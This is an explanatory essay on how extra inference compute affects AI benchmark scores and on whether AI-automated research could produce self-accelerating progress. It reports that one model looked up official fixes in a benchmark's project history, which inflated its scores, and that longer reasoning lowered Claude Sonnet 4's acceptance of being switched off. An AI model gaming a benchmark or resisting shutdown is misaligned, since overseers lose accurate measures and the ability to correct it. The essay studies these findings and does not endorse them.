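If there is no test, the assistant can choose the answer that comes up most often. This helps when the correct answer is the most common one, but does harm when a particular mistake is more common. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) tried this method with 20 answers per problem. GPT-5.2 solved 18 of 22 hard problems and got 10 of 78 easy ones wrong, for a net gain of eight. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14 hard problems but got 18 easy ones wrong, for a net loss of four that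 could be due to chance.

### What larger budgets add

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how scores rise with the number of tokens a model may use. They ran six models on five benchmarks and added earlier data from two tests of hacking skill, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. Budgets ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and it replaced part of its record of earlier work with a summary when the record grew too long.

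FrontierMath tests models on very hard mathematics problems, TerminalBench on command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro on making changes to real software. HealthBench grades medical conversations against criteria written by doctors. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
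| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose about as little as those on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, but the researchers increased its token budget by only 37% because the usual budget was already so large. Per tenfold increase in tokens, TerminalBench scores rose nearly as much as FrontierMath scores. HealthBench scores barely rose with more than 600 times as many tokens, which is much stronger evidence of a plateau.

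McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the full token budget with the score at half of it, converted the difference into points per tenfold increase in budget, and counted anything below one point as a plateau. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving on a set of hacking puzzles at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed.

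The threshold of one point per tenfold increase is only 0.3 points for the last doubling, so a few runs can decide whether a curve counts as rising. Each TerminalBench curve comes from 430 runs (86 tasks with five runs each), so two runs that first succeed in the second half of the budget are enough. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so a single late success is enough there. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also varied widely between models.

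### Why newer models often level off later

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than the others, most of which were still improving at 10 million tokens. To find out why, the researchers checked whether newer models solved more tasks, solved the same tasks more reliably, or needed fewer tokens. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, were more reliable on five, and needed fewer tokens on four.

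Newer models plateau later partly because the tasks that only they can solve tend to be hard, and hard tasks usually take more tokens. An older model can't solve those tasks at any budget in the test, so more tokens stop helping once it has finished the tasks it can do. A plateau that a company measured with last year's model may therefore be a poor guide to where this year's model will plateau.

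Extra computation can also stop helping for opposite reasons. In *The Last Ones*, a model has up to 100 million tokens to work through 32 stages of an attack on a simulated network. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much stronger Mythos Preview both levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck early, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the stages.

### How feedback changes the result

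In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, its score). In the other half, they told it only that its answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to submit again raised scores by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. On the other three benchmarks, the differences between runs with and without feedback were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

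A likely reason is that a model working on software can detect errors by running the code. On Humanity's Last Exam it had no tools, so the only new information it received was the researchers' verdict on its answers. In real use, the person asking usually can't tell the model that its first three answers were wrong, so the results with feedback are most realistic for work that a program can check.

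Parallel attempts depend even more on such a check. When the researchers divided the largest budget between ten runs and counted a success if any run succeeded, the average success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. It rose by six percentage points on TerminalBench and by less than three on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where each run needs a large budget to make progress. Newer models gained less from the split. On FrontierMath, the three newest did better with one long run than with ten short ones.

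*WybeCoder* (2026) tested models on writing programs together with computer-checkable proofs that the programs do what they should. Success kept rising over several orders of magnitude of inference compute. The best way to use the compute depended on how the system organised the work. Starting a second attempt became better than continuing the first after 22 model calls for a single agent, but only after 1,200 for a team of agents that divided up the proof and shared their progress.

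### Runs that last for hours

Research and engineering projects often have no single correct answer, only better and worse solutions. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 71 such tasks in ten categories, including speeding up software and formal mathematics. The models worked for up to 12 hours on one set of tasks and up to a fixed budget on the other, and the researchers recorded the best verified score so far at regular intervals.

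Average scores rose from 38.3 at the end of the first interval to 44.9 at the end of the run, but the share of models that improved on a given task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last. The models that still improved kept the average rising.

Returns per hour clearly diminished, but these figures don't show that returns per doubling of running time did. The intervals were equal in length, but the first doubled the running time, for example from two hours to four, while the last added only a fifth or a quarter. If improvements arrive at a steady rate per doubling and 83% of models improve during one doubling, only 37% to 43% should improve during the last interval. The actual figure was slightly higher, though the calculation is rough because it treats all models and tasks alike.

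Models also differed in when they improved. In computer systems optimisation, three models had made at least 91% of their later gains after using 60% of the budget, while GLM 5.2 had made 72%. In formal mathematics, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 began with similar scores that later diverged.

### A rule for stopping

Because some runs stall while others keep improving, Zheng and colleagues developed a rule for deciding whether to continue each run. At every checkpoint, the rule predicts how much the score will rise in the next interval and by the end of the budget. The predictions start from growth curves fitted to other models, then account for the run's own score, its recent progress and how long it has been stuck. If either predicted gain outweighs a penalty for the time it would take, the run continues for one more interval before the rule is applied again.

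Suppose the customer requires a 10-point gain to justify using the whole compute budget, and the run has used 60% of it. At the same rate, the next 20% of the budget must add 2 points, and the full remaining 40% must add 4. If the forecast gain is 1 point over the next 20% and 5 points in total by the end, the run continues, even though the next 20% alone wouldn't justify it. If the forecast is 1 point over the next 20% but only 3 in total by the end, the run stops because neither gain is large enough.

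The researchers replayed recorded runs and calculated what would have happened if the rule had stopped them.

| | AutoLab | EdgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Running time saved | 32.8% | 30.9% |
| Score lost (points) | 1.52 | 1.19 |
| Score lost, relative to a full run | 2.4% | 3.3% |

Deciding when to stop each run based on its progress works better than stopping every run at the same point. Using the same stopping point for every run to save 30% of the time would have lost about 10% of the score on AutoLab and 5% on EdgeBench.

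The savings may be smaller in practice. The rule had access to other models' attempts at the same tasks, which a company with a new problem won't have. For EdgeBench, the researchers had only average curves, which don't show how individual runs stall and recover. The AutoLab recordings are not yet public, so outsiders can't check the result. The rule also needs a reliable score at every checkpoint.

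### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Neither of these studies could have found that extra work does harm, because Zheng and colleagues kept each run's best score, and McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for any correct submission, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen's team counted only the first or last submission, success fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it.

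In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to bring out this kind of failure. In one, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but was right only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. In their reasoning, models tried to use every number in the question.

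In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing the model examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this. Longer reasoning also affected what some models wrote about being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it in 60% of answers with little reasoning and 47% with the most, while OpenAI's o3 accepted it slightly more often with more reasoning.

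The evidence from logic puzzles is harder to interpret. When the researchers controlled the amount of reasoning, Claude Opus 4 improved, then got worse, then recovered as it increased. When they compared several answers to the same puzzle, the longer ones were clearly less accurate. But a model writes more after it goes wrong, so the mistake may cause the extra length rather than result from it. On *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss models also reasoned longer on questions they got wrong, yet a higher effort setting improved their overall results.

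In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) interrupted five openly available models after every reasoning step and made them answer. Stopping each model at its first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. Nobody can use this method in practice because it requires knowing the correct answer, and it also gives credit for lucky guesses by models that keep changing their answers. Simply stopping earlier saved a lot of computation but did not prevent models from switching from correct answers to wrong ones. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured losses of 5.6 to 13.4 points from reasoning past the best stopping point, though most of the later steps changed nothing.

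### Do the models of 2026 still do this?

The strongest recent models usually improve with more effort. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests them on data analysis of the kind large companies do.

| Average score | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |

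Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max did slightly worse at "high" than at "medium". Qwen's drop may be partly due to its context window, which is smaller than the others' and fills sooner with longer reasoning.

On the spatial tasks of *Mine Odyssey* (2026), Claude Opus 5's score rose from 35.0% at low effort to 50.6% at max effort, which used 3.4 times as many output tokens. Each point gained took about 6,400 extra tokens between low and medium effort, and about 17,200 between high and max. As in chess, each doubling of tokens brought a similar gain, about 9 points between low and medium and about 8 between high and max.

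A model that already does well at its default setting has less to gain. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), models run experiments and give a range that should contain the true value. The share of Opus 5.5's submitted ranges that contained it rose from 62% at the default setting to 99% at maximum effort. GPT-6 Astra was already at 94% by default, and its accuracy measure improved by a factor of 2, compared with a factor of 23 for Opus 5.5.

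More reasoning effort can also let a model handle longer problems without preventing it from failing on still longer ones. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to follow long chains of statements about who stands in front of whom. At medium and high effort, it was nearly perfect on chains of length 1,024. At length 2,048 and high effort, it answered 94% of questions correctly with one wording but 65% with another that had the same meaning.

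Some studies still report scores that fall as effort increases. *Reveree* (2026) tests how well models work out what an unfamiliar program does. An Opus model scored 0.517 at low effort, 0.483 at "high" and 0.448 at "extra high". Those scores would fit 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29, so each drop may reflect a difference of only one challenge.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 TerminalBench tasks at "high" and 73 at "extra high". At the higher setting, it solved five tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved. If a coin toss decided each of those 13 changes, the split would be at least that uneven more than half the time, and the researchers found that such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. None of these tests repeats Gema and colleagues' test with apples and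 oranges, so irrelevant details may still distract the newest models.

Sun and colleagues also found that some of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning came from looking up the answer. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a model could find the official fix in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at "extra high". At "extra high", it solved 77% of tasks in that version but 59% after the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access.

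Higher effort also costs more on easy tasks that don't need it. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at "low" to $1.24 at "extra high". Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest setting and raising it only after a failed check. On every model and benchmark, this did at least as well as always using the highest setting, and it was cheaper for most of the commercial models. However, this method gets several attempts at a task, while the fixed setting gets only one. It also works only if a check can detect the failure.

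### What it costs to solve one more problem

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and many remain unsolved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 of the most interesting and apparently difficult ones. The models had to write each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a wrong proof has almost no chance of passing.

Each model had one attempt per problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets.

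| | Spending | Problems solved | Cost per problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt each, up to $300 | about $20,000 | 2 | $10,000 |
| All attempts together | over $220,000 | 5 | $44,000 |
| Difference | about $200,000 | 3 | $67,000 |

Eleven times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions. The researchers varied the setup in the further attempts and tried some problems more often than others, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. They also solved the first two problems again several times.

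The main run allows a cleaner comparison. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers calculated costs using an older model's prices. At Astra's actual prices, the failed attempts cost about $550 each. The extra spending allowed Astra to solve one more problem, at a cost of $405, but the official score doesn't count it.

The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 together, or some 2% of the total, and the cheapest solutions to the five solved problems add up to less than $1,600. Almost all the money went on failed attempts, including 172 at 56 problems that Astra never solved. Knowing in advance which problems Astra could solve would save far more than halving the price of tokens. A stopping rule like that of Zheng and colleagues would be difficult to apply here, because an unfinished proof has no score.

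A Lean proof offers certainty, but it can also be much longer than an ordinary proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes another Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved in an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a derivation of a known result that mathematicians can cite. Some of the failed attempts may have contained a correct idea that the model couldn't write out in Lean within its budget.

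AI could solve more than five of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them by proofs among the more than 700 that OpenAI released that month. Without knowing the cost of those proofs, we can't tell how much of the progress came from a better model and how much from more compute.

### Which tasks keep improving

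Scores level off early when a model is already close to the best possible result. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models could identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Going from low to extra-high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.5's score from 95.0% to 95.6%, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano gained more than seven points. At GPT-5.5's level, errors and disagreements in the human answers, which more reasoning can't correct, matter as much as the model's own errors.

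A lack of information can also stop improvement far below the ceiling. If a model has no information about whether two drugs interact, an hour of computation won't supply it. McFadyen and colleagues list missing knowledge and limits of the automatic grader as possible reasons for the plateau on HealthBench. On TerminalBench and in the hacking tests, by contrast, the model can try an action and receive the results, so each further step can bring in new information.

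How runs end is a clue to whether a larger token budget could help with a task. Without feedback, every HealthBench run ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. On TerminalBench, about a third of runs ran out of tokens while the model was still working. A larger budget can help only runs that run out of tokens, unless something else changes, such as the tools or the feedback.

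Extra attempts at a problem improve results if one of them is eventually correct and a reliable check can identify it. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the AI critic Gary Marcus cautions against generalising from mathematics, which offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice problems. Cancer research and most real-world decisions offer neither. Even with a perfect check, 63 of the 68 Erdős problems remained unsolved after all of Astra's attempts.

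If the programmer has a test that reproduces a bug, the assistant can spend all nine spare minutes on new attempts, and the programmer has to read only the one that passes. But no test can pick the clearest of ten web page layouts, so the programmer has to review them all. At 15 minutes per review and $60 an hour, that costs $150 of the programmer's time, however quickly and cheaply the assistant produced them.

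## Whether faster AI would speed up AI research itself

Unlike finishing a web page sooner, finishing a piece of AI research sooner may lead to a better AI assistant, which can then do the next piece of research faster still. Forecasters who think this feedback loop is strong may expect many years of progress to happen in one. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop in July 2025, describes increasingly automated AI research as a potential source of "major strategic surprise", although experts disagree about how likely that is.

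Premise 3, that AI can't shorten or remove the slow steps, is also harder to defend for AI research. Most of the work is digital, so researchers don't have to wait for a mouse to age or a patient to recover. But they still have to train models to test their ideas, which takes computing power and time.

### Labour, experiments and waiting

AI research needs compute for experiments, time for each training run to finish, and people (or AI systems) to think of ideas and write code. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the other 90% into experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model.

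More chips can shorten a training run. A run that needs 300,000 chip-days takes 30 days on 10,000 chips and 10 days on 30,000, if the work divides evenly among them. Faster researchers can't shorten that time unless they find a way to learn the same thing from a smaller run.

Suppose a team spends five days planning and coding an experiment, then waits ten days for the run. If AI does the planning and coding 50 times as fast, the whole cycle falls from 15 days to 10.1, a speed-up of only about 1.5 times, as Amdahl's law predicts. If the AI can also design a one-day run that answers the same question, the cycle falls to 1.1 days, nearly 14 times as fast as the original.

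AI researchers also compete with experiments for chips, because both run on the same hardware. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A laboratory that gets more chips can use them for more AI researchers, more experiments or shorter waits, so extra compute clearly does more here than increase speed. The effect of making the researchers faster without adding chips is much less clear.

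### The slow corporation

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) imagine a company whose researchers are much slower than ours. They compare it with a normal AI company of the near future and with one where AI does all the research. Each company has the same total compute over the whole period, equal to 10 million years of work by one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

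| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of today's leading companies | Similar to today's leading companies after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so the chips seem 50 times slower to them.

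Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves, which would mean that having fewer, slower and less talented researchers makes progress at least ten times slower. If having more, faster and more talented researchers speeds up progress by about as much, AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is about 20 times.

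Anyone who believes that SlowCorp would be crippled but that AutomatedCorp would hardly be faster than a normal company has to explain why research labour stops mattering just above the amount we happen to have. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who have the same chips as we do but think 50 times more slowly. The aliens could argue just as confidently that faster researchers wouldn't help them, and we would know that they were wrong.

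However, losing most of an input can slow progress enormously even when adding more of it helps little. Suppose progress is the harmonic mean of labour and compute, the average used earlier to illustrate Benjamin Jones's model of research. SlowCorp has 1/250 of NormalCorp's researcher-years, so its progress is 2/(250 + 1), or about 1/125 of NormalCorp's. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as many researcher-years as NormalCorp but progresses just under twice as fast.

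Greenblatt and Lifland discuss this objection using the example of wheat, which needs both land and water. They reply that the compute available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so labour and compute seem unlikely to be in balance only within some narrow range. A commenter on the post answered that the number of experiments close in size to the largest models had not grown in the same way. If those are the experiments that matter, the growth in total compute is weak evidence against the objection.

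The imagined companies differ in other ways that could distort the comparison. People need time to settle into a project, so they may get less done in a week than a fiftieth of what they would in a year. (Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate.) A company may also depend on a handful of brilliant researchers, so SlowCorp would lose a lot by not having them and AutomatedCorp would gain less from having 200,000. To allow for people duplicating each other's work, the thought experiment cuts SlowCorp's staff only fivefold but multiplies AutomatedCorp's by 50. The factor of 20 is still a guess, and no real laboratory has come close to either extreme.

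### Can researchers replace compute?

Whether researchers can replace compute depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. If researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute, a laboratory with an elasticity of 2.58 uses six times as much compute per researcher, because it can get the same results with fewer people and more experiments. At an elasticity of 1, it uses twice as much. At 0, it keeps the same mix, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

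With a fixed number of chips, adding research labour could speed up progress without limit if the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips is 1 or more. If it is below 1, the number of chips limits how fast progress can go.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this number from the history of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They examined how compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries, and did the calculation in two ways.

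| | Counting all research compute | Counting experiments as large as the biggest models |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated elasticity | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Meaning | Labour can easily replace compute | Labour can't replace experiments |

An elasticity below zero is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two answers differ because compute got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If a unit of compute costs a tenth as much as before but the largest models take 100 times as many units, one full-sized experiment costs ten times as much. In the first calculation, companies bought much more compute as its price fell, which suggests that compute and labour can replace each other. In the second, they spent a growing share of their money on large experiments as these got more expensive, which suggests that people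 couldn't take the place of those experiments.

Which is right matters a great deal. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, AI research can set off runaway progress on fixed hardware only if each improvement makes the next so much easier that human researchers alone would eventually have done the same. They consider that condition fairly implausible.

The data can't settle the question. They include no separate figures for research compute, so both estimates rely on the assumption that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Both could be wrong if the fraction changed over time, though its exact value doesn't matter because a constant factor drops out of the calculation. The assumption is especially damaging to the second estimate, which controls for training compute. That control leaves research compute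 with no variation of its own, so the result depends entirely on how the number of employees, including sales and office staff, moved with prices.

Whitfill and Wu urge caution about their own findings, and they call them inconclusive in a later paper with Cunningham and colleagues. The group proposes that a laboratory give randomly chosen teams different amounts of research labour and compute, then measure each team's progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

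### The case against a tight bottleneck

A few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute would probably limit AI research less than economists' estimates for other industries suggest. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Davidson calculated the maximum speed of progress with fixed compute, using the same kind of formula as Benjamin Jones, in which a more negative θ means a tighter bottleneck. The table adds the speeds before that maximum is reached, calculated from the same formula with labour and compute weighted equally.

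| θ | Elasticity | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with 100,000 times the labour | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 316 | None |

Whether θ is −0.2 or 0 makes little difference with 100 times the labour, but with 100,000 times the labour, research goes 20 times as fast if θ is −0.2 and 316 times as fast if it is 0. Davidson therefore expects that limited compute wouldn't prevent AI research from accelerating at first but could well do so later.

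He gives several reasons for thinking that θ is close to zero in AI research. Economists usually measure what happens when the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, and applying the result to a change by a factor of many thousands is a very large extrapolation. Their studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast with researchers who all matched a company's top employee as with researchers who all matched its median one. Over a longer period, companies also find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and fast AI researchers might do that in days.

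Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. A sceptic could object that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't change how many of those fit on a laboratory's chips. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving even though the world could run far fewer such experiments in 2025 than ten years earlier, because the largest models had grown faster than the supply of chips.

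This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, at which fewer large experiments would have slowed progress no matter how many people worked on them. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same years and may have made up for the drop in large experiments.

Some evidence also suggests that small experiments can't replace large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train small models 1.5-fold a year and the largest models 2.5-fold, so some improvements help only at a large scale. If that is generally true, a laboratory that stopped adding chips would eventually get little from further ideas, however quickly its AI researchers produced them.

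Davidson also argues that a maximum speed of AI research below ten times today's is implausible, because unlimited brilliant researchers could do so much with the same chips. They could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of software. But sceptics doubt that this would speed up research so much, so the argument will mainly persuade people who already agree. Davidson tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone will increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year.

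### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback loop in AI research as it stood in September 2026. In this loop, a better algorithm makes the next AI model more capable, the more capable model adds to the laboratory's research effort, and the extra effort produces further improvements in algorithms. If each improvement leads to a larger one, progress accelerates even when the laboratory adds no staff or chips.

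The first step is the easiest to estimate. Making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. For the last step, the researchers assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, since both had been growing about threefold a year. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point on the index increases research effort by at least about 15% (1% ÷ 0.065).

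One estimate of the actual increase comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the time of the older model, studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

At 9%, an initial improvement of 1% leads to a further 0.6%, then about 0.3%, and so on, for a total of a little over 2%. The loop speeds up progress, but the effect dies down by itself. Staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive over those 16 points to reach the threshold. The researchers conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

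This conclusion could easily change with different inputs. The same paper lists a more recent estimate that algorithms as a whole improve tenfold a year. If research effort still grew only threefold, the threshold would be about 7% per point, and the loop would already be above it. On the other hand, the researchers consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would mean only 4% per point. An average since February 2025 is also a poor guide to the latest models, which may add much more per point than the early ones did.

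The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better models, which a laboratory can use to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. They mention limits on that growth, such as electricity and local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

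### What Anthropic reports

Better AI can help research by doing the same tasks with less compute or by taking over tasks that only people could do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes both effects in one model but leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. Anthropic mostly publishes figures on how many tasks AI has taken over.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Engineers merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the reported gain was fourfold, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

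AI can write a large share of the code without speeding up research much. If writing code took a quarter of a researcher's time, doing it instantly would make the whole job only a third faster. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

The company's own tests show that Claude can outperform people on some research tasks but still needs them for others. In one test, the model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 managed about threefold in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, two people closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in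 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and Davidson's argument depends partly on small experiments doing so.

Anthropic also looked at 129 moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and found that Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time. When it looked at moments where the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

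In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did at least a large part of the task in more than 90% of the work. None of the work was fully autonomous. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude itself judged how automated each one was.

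The rise from under 1% to 26% probably makes the underlying change look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just short of the "leads" level in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all to that level at about the same time. The figure also doesn't measure how much faster the research went. Even on a task it leads, Claude may still spend most of the time waiting for a training run or for its supervisor.

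All of these figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders have had little chance to check them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's claim of February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of its entry-level researchers. The claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already mastered most of the company's tests. So outsiders depend on the staff's impressions for Anthropic's claims that AI speeds up its research and that AI can't replace its researchers. If research has become much faster, independent measures should eventually show it, and Epoch AI's index is a reasonable one to watch.

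### How bottlenecks change forecasts

The table of speeds gives an idea of how much a forecast depends on the assumed bottleneck. Suppose a laboratory gets AI researchers equivalent to 100 times its current staff, with no additional chips. Ten years of progress in algorithms at today's pace would take about five years if θ is −1, 20 months if it is −0.2 and one year if it is 0. With 100,000 times the staff, it would still take five years in the first case, but only six months in the second and less than two weeks in the third. (These times are too short if ideas get harder to find, as they have in most fields.)

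In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made one of the year's faster forecasts, a 60% chance of an AI that could "autonomously build its own successor" before 2029. As quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the forecast covers what AI will be able to do, not how quickly the successor would arrive. A system could meet Clark's description even if each training run took months.

In Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's slower scenario, also from 2026, tight bottlenecks across the economy leave income per person in 2060 only 13% above its earlier trend. That scenario covers the whole economy, so Clark could still be right about AI laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to come first in work that a computer can easily check, such as software and mathematics, than in all work at once. Reed likewise argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that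 automating AI research isn't enough to produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. Anthropic expects Amdahl's law to apply even if AI learns to build its own successors, because even a more intelligent AI would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use.
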